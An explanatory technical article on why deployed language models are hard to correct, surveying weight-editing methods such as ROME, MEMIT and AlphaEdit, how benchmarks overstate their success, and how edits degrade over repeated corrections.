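# Correcting Deployed AI Models When Knowledge Cannot Be Updated Cheaply

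## Why a trained model cannot be corrected like a database

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run these models as assistants, which sometimes state falsehoods, repeat outdated facts, or behave in ways their developers did not want. A correction is any change meant to stop a deployed model from doing these things. Correcting a database is routine because a clerk can overwrite a record and every later query will return the new value. No known method corrects a language model as reliably. Developers instead use substitutes, some of which change the weights and some of which do not.

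### How training stores a fact

Training begins with random weights and a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program measures the error as a loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. It then works out how a small change in each weight $w$ would affect that loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

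$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this update over trillions of tokens, and nobody chooses where a fact is stored. Training on a sentence about the capital of France slightly changes an enormous number of weights, and training on the next sentence, about something else, changes many of the same weights again.

Most research on where facts end up points to one component. A model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. An MLP consists of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming list of numbers $x$ with its own input weights $k_i$ and adds its output weights $v_i$ to the result, in proportion to the match:

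$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Researchers call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) credits Geva and colleagues with observing, in 2021 and 2022, that knowledge is often stored in such pairs. The terms come from databases, where a query finds the record with the matching key. They are misleading for an MLP because $x$ partly matches many keys at once, in layer after layer, and the answer is the sum of their contributions.

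A model cannot store each fact in a single weight, because a weight holds too few bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two estimates of a weight's capacity, about 2 bits from Allen-Zhu and Li's work with artificial facts and about 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the answer alone would fill three to five weights, even with perfect packing.

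A language model retrieves a fact through several layers, and often more than one set of layers can produce it. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested two models with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", replacing the internal signals for Merkel at chosen layers with those for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need its own signals at those layers. On average, a fact needed about six stages of processing in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial encoding of the name. For roughly 80 percent of facts, the study also found a different set of layers, reaching deeper into the network, that could produce the same answer. Correcting the first set may therefore leave the second able to produce the old answer. The practical importance of this is unclear,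 because the study found the second set only by intervening in the models, and it is not known whether they use it in ordinary operation.

Correcting a model's answer to an open question may not change its answer to the multiple-choice version. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested 230 simple facts at saved stages of a model's training, asking for each one in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false. If the model kept each fact in one place, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be retrievable in any other format it had mastered. This did not happen when expected in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 usable cases, or in 50.3 percent of cases for a larger model. In a second experiment, the team searched other models for small sets of components tied to one fact in one format. In a representative case, switching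 off such a set cut accuracy on that fact by 29 to 89 percent in the target format, but by at most 8 percent in other formats.

The same weights can also affect unrelated facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes "John" a likelier output in two unrelated contexts: text about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Changing that neuron's output to correct a fact about the tool risks altering what the model says about the Gospel.

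Researchers disagree about how typical such neurons are. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied one model and found that most neurons have a single function or one that clearly dominates, though some are mixed. Silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Shone and Dunlap's results partly support Goodfire's, since a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

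These findings help more with finding a fact than with overwriting one. Even a neuron dedicated to Colorado is used for every fact about Colorado, and Shone and Dunlap also report that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

### A fixed model in a changing world

Developers deliberately keep released models fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, and that it releases updated versions under new identifiers. A business that has tested its product on one snapshot (a fixed version that customers can keep using) can therefore expect the same model next month. However, the systems around the model, including the safety classifiers that screen its traffic, can change under the same identifier, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour.

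A deployed model's knowledge goes out of date while the model remains in use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the training data for one 2026 model end in January of that year. Anthropic released the model on June 9 and will not retire it before June 9, 2027, when its newest training data will be more than sixteen months old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for the model of that name. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists models as far back as Claude Opus 3, whose data run to August 2023, and warns that a model may not be aware of anything after its cutoff.

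### One outdated dose limit and six tests

Suppose an assistant's training data listed 40 mg as the maximum daily dose of Fendorol, a fictional painkiller. After the data was collected, a regulator links that dose to liver damage and halves the limit to 20 mg. The assistant still answers 40 mg. Its developer applies a correction, and six tests measure how well it worked.

1. The correction appears in answer to a direct question. A user asks for the maximum daily dose of Fendorol and gets "20 mg".
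2. It holds under rewording. The assistant gives the same limit in a multiple-choice quiz, in Portuguese, and to someone who misspells the name.
3. Its consequences follow. When a user wants a weekly medication plan, the assistant schedules one 20 mg tablet a day and not two.
4. Unrelated knowledge comes through unharmed. The limits for other painkillers stay right, and the assistant does not start refusing every question about doses.
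5. It lasts, through a long conversation, through later corrections about other drugs, and into the next version of the model.
6. An outsider can check it. A hospital pharmacist with no access to the weights can find out which version carries the new limit and test it there.

The direct question is the easiest of these tests to pass and provides the weakest evidence. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) credits a model with knowing a fact only if it answers correctly across a range of equivalent phrasings. The paper measures encoding separately, by whether the model can reproduce the fact in its original context. An assistant could meet the encoding standard for Fendorol's new limit by completing the regulator's notice word for word, and still tell a patient the limit is 40.

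A correction can also pass one test and fail another in the same experiment. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* trained small Llama 3 models on tens of thousands of machine-written documents per false claim, such as the claim that cake batter needs frozen butter. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, then estimated how strongly the model represented various statements as true. In the 8-billion-weight model, the score for the cake claim rose by 0.38, but the score for related statements that should have risen with it fell by 0.02. Unrelated knowledge also suffered. The gap in score between plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 across three such claims. Training on mathematics problems also narrowed the gap, to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the whole cause.

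### What else should change when one fact changes

Checking the consequences of a correction assumes that somebody knows what they are. Often nobody does.

Researchers speak of changing what a model believes. A belief here is a claim that the model consistently states and acts on, and the word implies nothing about experience. An assistant that answers "20 mg" and then schedules a 40 mg dose has no settled belief about Fendorol. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that models always have beliefs to edit, even in a modest sense. A model trained on the writing of many authors may imitate different ones in different contexts, so an edit might change what it says when imitating one author but not the others. Later training towards truthful answers pushes a model towards a single consistent set of claims, but the extent of this effect is unknown.

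Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with model editing, and several would remain even if models had beliefs and a tool could edit them perfectly. One of their examples is the news that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both men are American, both are Canadian, or both are something else. Philosophers have worked on belief revision for decades without agreeing on a rule for such cases. The right conclusion also depends on what the reasoner believed beforehand, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

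An edit also usually comes without a source or a reason. For example, an edit might say only "The limit for Fendorol is 20 mg." If the reason is liver damage, the assistant's advice to heavy drinkers should change too. If the manufacturer has made a more potent version of the drug, the advice perhaps should not change. Someone updating a database never has to work out the reason, because whoever reads the record draws the inferences.

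To get a case with known answers, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They trained an 83-million-weight model from scratch on simple sentences adapted from Wikidata, an open database of facts, in which some properties made others likely: where a person studied, for instance, affected that person's probable occupation. To the same data they fitted a Bayesian model, which counts how often properties occur together and computes what an ideal reasoner would conclude. For a person $s$, the probability of an occupation $o$ is

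$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_{u} p(o \mid u)\, p(u \mid s)$$

where $u$ runs over the possible places of study. Tell this reasoner that $s$ went to a different university, and the second factor changes; the sum then fixes how far each occupation should rise or fall.

In the cases where the ideal reasoner changed its answer about the second fact, the edited language model named the new university 100 percent of the time but the correct new occupation only 1 percent of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. In the Fendorol example, this would be like a model that answers the direct question and unrelated questions almost perfectly but still gets the medication plan wrong.

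The 1 percent figure calls for caution because the model was tiny, it did not handle words like "not" and "or" correctly even before the edit, and the team tried only one method, a light form of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). The team says a larger model might do better. However, it also points out that almost all tests of editing turn a true answer into a false one, and that earlier work by Hase and others had found it easier to plant a falsehood than to repair a mistake. Published success rates may therefore overstate how well the methods fix errors.

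### The routes of correction and what they cost

Full retraining is an expensive way to correct a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models, roughly a tenth of its spending on research computing. The rest went to experiments and other research, so a developer repeating a known training method on new data would pay closer to $500 million than to the full amount. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg), using Epoch AI's data to July 2026, puts the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027.

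Correcting a model by adding text to its input is comparatively cheap. A developer can add a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, or use retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to each question and adds them to the input. Either way, the developer pays for the extra tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $8 for Claude Fable 5.2. At the lower price, a 50-token sentence giving Fendorol's new limit adds $200 to the cost of a million requests, and a 2,000-token leaflet adds less than a cent to each question that needs it. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for input it has already cached, so an instruction that never changes costs less to repeat.

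Three options fall between these extremes. A weight edit is a small calculated change to chosen weights, meant to alter one fact. A filter is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. A rollback restores an earlier version of the model.

| Route | What it changes | Who can apply it | Usual time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Chosen weights, for one fact | Whoever holds the weights: the developer, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download | Often no more than 20–40 gradient steps, by Hase and colleagues' account; testing comes on top |
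| Fine-tuning | Many weights, or a small trained add-on to them | Holders of the weights, and customers where the developer sells the service | One pass over 40,000 to 80,000 documents per claim in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* |
| System prompt | Instructions before each conversation | The developer, or a business building on the model | Minutes to write; $4 to $8 per million tokens on the two Anthropic models above, on every request |
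| Retrieval | Documents in the model's input | Whoever runs the document store | As long as it takes to replace a document; the same token prices, plus the search |
| Filter | What reaches the model or the user | Whoever runs the service | Quick for a simple rule, slower for a trained classifier; needs no new model identifier at Anthropic |
| Rollback | The whole model version | The service's operator, or a customer who can still select the old snapshot | A switch of version, while the old one remains available; the newer version's improvements go too |
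| Full retraining | All weights | The developer | Months; up to hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models |

A deployed model may have no update that is both easy and reliable, because the text given to it is easy to change but its weights are not. That claim needs testing, since both halves have weaknesses. Twenty gradient steps take very little computing. If a weight edit takes a lot of work, the work lies in finding out what else the edit changed and repeating the process for the next thousand facts. Adding a line to the system prompt takes almost no work, but it leaves the old dose limit in the weights, and the model has to follow the line every time.

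Weights may also be getting easier to refresh. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a release date of September 1, 2026, twelve weeks after Fable 5, and a data cutoff five months later than its predecessor's. These dates show the pace of releases but not how the newer model was made, and it may well have come from further training rather than a fresh start. To overturn the premise, a developer would need to change a deployed model's weights in a way that passes all six tests and costs about as much as a prompt.

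## Editing one fact in the weights

Editing a language model's weights is the closest equivalent to overwriting a stored record. The most studied methods, known as locate-then-edit, look for the part of the network that contributes most to producing a fact, then calculate a change to that part alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They built ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. Its successors have superseded it as a tool but still follow the same steps.

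### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and used a test called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On the first run, the model predicts "Seattle". On the second, the researchers add random noise to the signals for "Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores a single internal signal, at one layer and one token, to its value from the first run. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, that signal carries much of the information needed for the answer.

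Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one signal at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs and little through attention. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up stored facts as the model finishes reading a name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

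An important signal is not necessarily the only one, though, since Hochman and colleagues found that a different set of layers can often produce the same answer. ROME can still work because the outputs of all the layers add up, so an edit at one layer can outweigh the old fact without erasing it. The old answer is probably still there when the two are similar in strength, which may also be why edits fail in the ways described below.

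### Calculating the change

ROME treats the MLP at the chosen layer as a store of keys and values, but uses these words for larger objects than one neuron's weights. The key $k$ is the list of all the neurons' activations at one point in the text. Multiplying $k$ by the matrix $W$, which holds the output weights of all the neurons, gives the value $Wk$.

To find the key $k_*$ for Fendorol, the software would run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in the drug's name, and average the activations at the last token. This average represents the drug but hardly reflects the question about its dose, because the random texts are not about doses.

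With the model's weights held fixed, gradient descent searches for the new value $v_*$, an MLP output that would make the model complete "The maximum daily dose of Fendorol is" with "20 mg". A second term in the search penalises any change in how the model completes "Fendorol is a", so that the edit does not also change the model's description of the drug.

What remains is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that gives exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

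$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, the key covariance, summarises which keys occur in ordinary text; Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The change is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. Its effect on any other key $k$ follows directly:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

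The fraction is the share of the correction applied to $k$. It is one for the edited key, zero for a key that has nothing in common with it, and between zero and one for a similar key. Dividing by $C$ makes the change smaller in directions that are common in ordinary text.

A case with two dimensions shows the problem. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key at first returns itself. The key $(1,0)$ stands for Fendorol and must now give $(0,1)$:

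$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Fendorol now correctly gives $(0,1)$, and an unrelated drug with the key $(0,1)$ still gives $(0,1)$. But the output for a related painkiller with the key $(0.8,0.6)$ has changed from $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0,1.4)$. The painkiller received 80% of Fendorol's correction, even though its own dose limit never changed.

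Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so most keys overlap far less than this. To measure the interference, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, along with prompts about similar subjects whose answers an edit should not change. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the planted answer was more probable than the true one for practically every direct prompt and for 96.4 percent of rephrasings. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of prompts, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did as well on the direct prompts but reduced the score for neighbouring subjects to 40.4 percent.

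These are good results, with two reservations. The test only measures which of two answers the model rates as more probable, and the model never has to state either. A ROME edit also works in only one direction, so teaching the model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark does not teach it that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle.

### Many facts at once, with protection for the rest

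ROME edits one fact at a time. In the same year, some of the same researchers extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). MEMIT stacks the new keys as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $V_1$, then looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together.

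The derivation rests on an assumption about training, namely that the existing weights already fit the old pairs $K_0, V_0$ as well as possible. In that case $WK_0K_0^{\top} = V_0K_0^{\top}$. The best weights for both sets must satisfy

$$(W+\Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}) = V_0K_0^{\top}+V_1K_1^{\top}$$

and subtracting the equation for the old pairs leaves

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

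$C_0$ stands in for $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which nobody can observe directly. MEMIT estimates it from sample text and multiplies the estimate by a number that sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new ones.

This makes the edit a compromise. If $C_0$ were the identity in the two-dimensional example, MEMIT would move Fendorol's output only halfway, to $(0.5,0.5)$, but would also halve the damage to the related painkiller. In practice, MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, six in GPT-J. It starts with the lowest and recalculates after each one, because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

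MEMIT wrote 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J, which has six billion weights. The edited model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the original answer in 98.9 percent of cases and 88.6 percent of rephrasings, but the score for neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 percent. The edits took 7.4 hours, or less than three seconds per fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent locate-then-edit methods.

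Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a constraint. They estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for directions that these keys do not use. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ with eigenvalues of (almost) zero point in those directions. Stacked as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, they give a projection $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$. Any update multiplied by $P$ then leaves the outputs for the chosen facts as they were:

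$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Within this limit, AlphaEdit can concentrate on the new facts. For a first batch of edits, the change it adds to the weights is

$$\Delta P = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}P\,(K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ comes from a term that keeps the update small. Later batches add a term to protect the edits already made.

In the toy example, protecting one drug's output changes another's. Suppose the related painkiller at $(0.8,0.6)$ is on the protected list. If we leave out the term that keeps the update small, the new matrix has rows $(0,1.33)$ and $(1,-0.33)$. Fendorol gives $(0,1)$, and the related painkiller returns $(0.8,0.6)$ again. But the unrelated drug at $(0,1)$, which ROME had left unchanged, now returns $(1.33,-0.33)$. If that drug is protected too, the protected keys span the whole plane, so no edit is possible.

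A real layer has much more room, but the room is still limited. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only what the Wikipedia sample represents. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's planted answers came out ahead 98.9 percent of the time, but the score for neighbouring subjects had dropped from 89.5 to 67.9 percent. MEMIT scored lower on both measures, at 65.7 and 51.6 percent.

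### How the usual test gives the answer away

Scores near 100 percent suggest that editing works for a single fact. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested this by using editing for its stated purpose, correcting a model's errors. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question sets and kept those that the model being tested got wrong. For each one, they edited the right answer into a fresh copy of the model and asked the question again, letting the model write its reply unaided. A second language model judged the replies.

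Six methods averaged 38.5 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat. Under the usual test, the same methods averaged 96.8 percent on the same questions.

| Method | How it works | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Locate-then-edit | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Locate-then-edit | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | A trained helper network predicts the weight change | 94.2% | 33.3% |
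| WISE | Added memory; original weights stay the same | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Added memory; original weights stay the same | 98.3% | 1.2% |

Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. A model normally writes each word on the basis of its own earlier words. Under teacher forcing, the test program feeds it the correct answer's earlier words instead, whatever the model would have written. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the score is the share of positions at which the model's top choice is right:

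$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_y P(y \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) = a_t\right]$$

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". When the edited model in their example generates an answer on its own, it starts with "Beyoncé" and goes on to name her as the writer. Under teacher forcing, the program replaces "Beyoncé" with "BC", and the model continues with "Jean". It gets the next word wrong, but the program supplies the correct "and", and the model then produces "Toby" and "Gad". The model therefore scores three out of five, even though the answer it gives on its own is wrong.

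Teacher forcing inflates scores when the scoring gives credit for fragments that the model would never have reached by itself. It would matter less if only complete answers counted, because a model that predicts every word correctly when given the correct preceding words would also produce the full answer without help, provided it always takes its top choice.

The test also reveals the length of the answer, because it stops as soon as the correct answer would end. In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, with an instruction placed before each question, this mattered more than supplying the correct words. Taking away the correct words lowered ROME's word-by-word score from 93.0 to 85.1 percent, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered ROME's share of acceptable answers from 78.3 to 55.6 percent. Some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it, and others went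 on to say something false. A user could ignore the repetition, but "20 mg" followed by an invented exception would be a dangerous answer to a question about Fendorol.

The 38.5 percent figure is a good reason to be wary of published scores, but it is a poor estimate of how any particular method performs. It is lowered by GRACE and WISE, which don't change the original weights. The other four methods average 52 percent. On Llama 3 8B, ROME reached 69.1 percent on the same kind of question and 87.7 percent on CounterFact. Rewording the question lowers scores further. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME's score fell from 58.5 percent to 41.1 percent when the team paraphrased the question.

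### Correcting mistakes the models really made

Many editing tests also include facts that need no correction. CounterFact replaces truths with falsehoods, and other common sets contain facts that the model already has right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that unedited Llama 2 7B correctly answered between 37 and 61 percent of the questions in three such sets. A high score after editing is therefore weaker evidence of correction than it seems.

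A newer benchmark tests editing methods on real errors. It turns Wikidata facts from nine domains into questions for three models with seven or eight billion weights. It keeps only the questions each model answered wrongly, about 2,000 per model, so every score before editing is zero. FT-M, which had scored nearly 100 percent on older benchmarks, corrected only around 60 percent of the errors in two of the models. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount, and ROME did somewhat better.

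Editing also worked best on the direct question. The team asked about the same facts in other forms, including yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Before any edit, the models got some of these right despite failing the direct question. Most editing methods improved these scores only slightly, and some made them worse.

The next questions depended on the corrected fact. For example, if an edit changes a model's answer for OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to his successor, Jakub Pachocki, the model should also change the chief scientist's birthplace from Russia to Poland. Most edited models did worse on these questions than the same models with no edit. Only putting the new fact in the prompt improved the answers, and only marginally. These results agree with those from Hase and colleagues' tiny model, which almost never got the consequences of an edit right, though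 the models here were about a hundred times larger.

GRACE came first in this benchmark on the direct question, but Yang and colleagues ranked it last. Both results can be right, because the two tests worded the prompt differently. Huang and colleagues asked exactly the question they had used to make the edit, which suits GRACE because it looks up stored corrections when a query resembles one it has seen. Yang and colleagues put an instruction before the question, and the lookup mostly failed. Huang and colleagues saw the same weakness when they varied the wording. This rules GRACE out for a deployed assistant, since the developer cannot know how a patient will phrase the question.

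### When the answer has to take another form

If a model has learned a new fact, adding "not" to a prompt about that fact should change its answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine editing methods, four datasets and two models. In one example, they edited a model to give English as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

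All nine methods failed on all four datasets. The team also ran the reverse experiment, editing the models with the sentence that her language is *not* English. The models still answered "English" to both prompts.

Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a small, meaningless change to an input forces a network to give a chosen output. Editing likewise looks for the smallest change that produces the target word. The calculation includes no case where that word would be wrong, so it can find a shortcut between "Darrieux" and "English" that bypasses the meaning of the sentence. The way ROME works makes this plausible. The edited layer adds a signal favouring "English" when the model processes "Darrieux", before it reaches "is" or "is not". The signal is therefore the same in both cases, and only later processing could distinguish them.

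The negation result needs some caution, since small language models can be bad at negation even without editing, as Hase and colleagues' model was. A second test, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem by asking the edited models whether the new statement is true or false, so that the correct reply no longer contains the planted word. Every editing method did significantly worse on this test than on the direct question. If the edit had changed what the model treats as true, judging the statement should have been about as easy as completing it.

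In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a multiple-choice version of the same idea. Their self-assessment test gives the model its old answer and the new one, and in some runs "uncertain" as a third option, and asks it to choose based on its own knowledge. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model gives the new answer in open-ended responses but does not choose it from the list.

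The test used 1,000 cases on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after all 1,000 facts had been written into the same model. Scores fell even before the harder test. AlphaEdit's score dropped from 96.16 percent with teacher forcing to 78.00 percent without it, and from 92.09 to 67.80 percent on rephrased questions.

In the self-assessment test, the unedited model chose the new answer 33.7 percent of the time. Two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, hardly improved on that, and both are clear cases of surface compliance. The model edited with RLEdit chose the new answer 41.9 percent of the time, although it had written that answer in 72.5 percent of cases. With UltraEdit, the figures were 37.3 and 58.5 percent. RLEdit's self-assessment score was low even though the edit had made the new answer far more probable than the old one when the question stood alone.

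The result for AlphaEdit is less clear. The edited model chose the new answer 79.4 percent of the time, about as often as it wrote that answer. But when the prompt also contained text supporting the old answer, the share fell to 5.9 percent, lower than the unedited model's 14.0 percent under the same conditions. An assistant edited this way might give Fendorol's new limit correctly for weeks, then go back to 40 mg as soon as a user pasted in an old leaflet.

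### What defenders of editing can still claim

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the published code and got nearly the same scores as the original paper for direct prompts, rephrasings and neighbouring subjects on all three original models. The method also worked on newer models. With Qwen2.5-3B, the planted answer came out ahead in 99.8 percent of cases. Critics have mostly shown that such scores measure less than readers assumed, not that the edits do nothing.

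Defenders of editing can also argue that a single careful edit does little harm elsewhere in the model. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects when they tested single edits, and ROME repaired more than two thirds of the errors it was applied to in Llama 3 8B. For a developer with one urgent mistake to fix, a two-in-three chance of success may justify a few seconds of computing, as long as somebody checks the model's free-text answers to several phrasings of the question and keeps the old weights. A series of edits to the same model is harder to defend, and so is any edit that must survive later fine-tuning.

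Some of the failures may be repairable. A model that gives the right answer and then rambles on has absorbed the answer, and a method that also taught it when to stop would recover part of the loss. Liu and colleagues are more pessimistic because they see a trade-off between precision and full meaning. In their view, nothing makes a method that changes as little as possible alter more than the link between a name and a word. That argument is strong against methods that train only on the positive statement, but weaker against a method whose calculation includes negated, reversed and true-or-false versions of the same fact. Such a method would, however, lose some of the speed and simplicity that make editing attractive.

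An editing method can also fail when it is moved to a different model. In tests by Suresh and Hariharan, AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where the planted answer came out ahead less than half the time. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the rest, which probably breaks the assumption that a calculated change keeps its intended size. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when the probability scores were excellent. Replacing a faulty text generator in the published code fixed this for the unedited models but not for the edited ones, and they could not tell whether the edits or the remaining code caused the incoherence.

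Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The largest is GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, and most of the critical tests stop at eight billion. Memory is one reason. Gu and colleagues report that RLEdit needed almost 80 gigabytes of graphics memory for an eight-billion-weight model. Outsiders also cannot edit models whose weights the developer keeps private, which rules out most of the leading assistants. Size could make editing easier or harder. A larger model should handle "not" better and stop when an answer is complete, which might remove some of the failures. But it may also have more ways of producing the old answer, and an edit would have to override all of them.

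## How long weight edits last

Researchers usually test a weight edit immediately after making it. In a deployed model, corrections have to last for months, while the developer adds more corrections, someone fine-tunes the model for a new task, and users paste in outdated documents. Some editing methods lose everything within a few hundred further edits, while others hold up through half a million, at least on the measures their designers chose.

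### A thousand edits in a row

Suppose the developer corrects Fendorol's dose limit today and a fact about some other drug every day after that. Each edit also shifts the output for related keys, just as the painkiller in the two-dimensional example received 80 percent of Fendorol's correction. ROME and MEMIT keep these shifts small for keys that are common in ordinary text, but their formulas have no term for earlier edits, so the fiftieth correction can damage the first. AlphaEdit includes a term that protects earlier edits.

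Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model, using questions that all three of their models had originally failed. As in their single-edit tests, the models wrote their answers unaided. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Method | Errors corrected, one edit per model | Errors corrected after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
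| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

Models edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost the corrections and nearly everything else. FT-M kept about half of its corrections, but the model could no longer answer most unrelated questions. GRACE preserved the rest of the model because it changed hardly any answers. Across the three models, FT-M corrected 40.5 percent of the errors. The paper reports an average of 9.3 percent for the other methods, but that figure matches its results table only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is below 3 percent.

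Performance declines well before the thousandth edit. In a smaller experiment, the team used MEMIT to make five successive batches of 20 edits in Llama 3 8B. The first batch worked well initially but became less effective as the others followed, and each new batch was less effective from the start than the one before. MEMIT did best when it calculated all the edits together, so a developer could keep the original weights and recalculate the whole list whenever a new correction came in. Even so, at 1,000 edits, neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached a score of 30 percent with any batch size.

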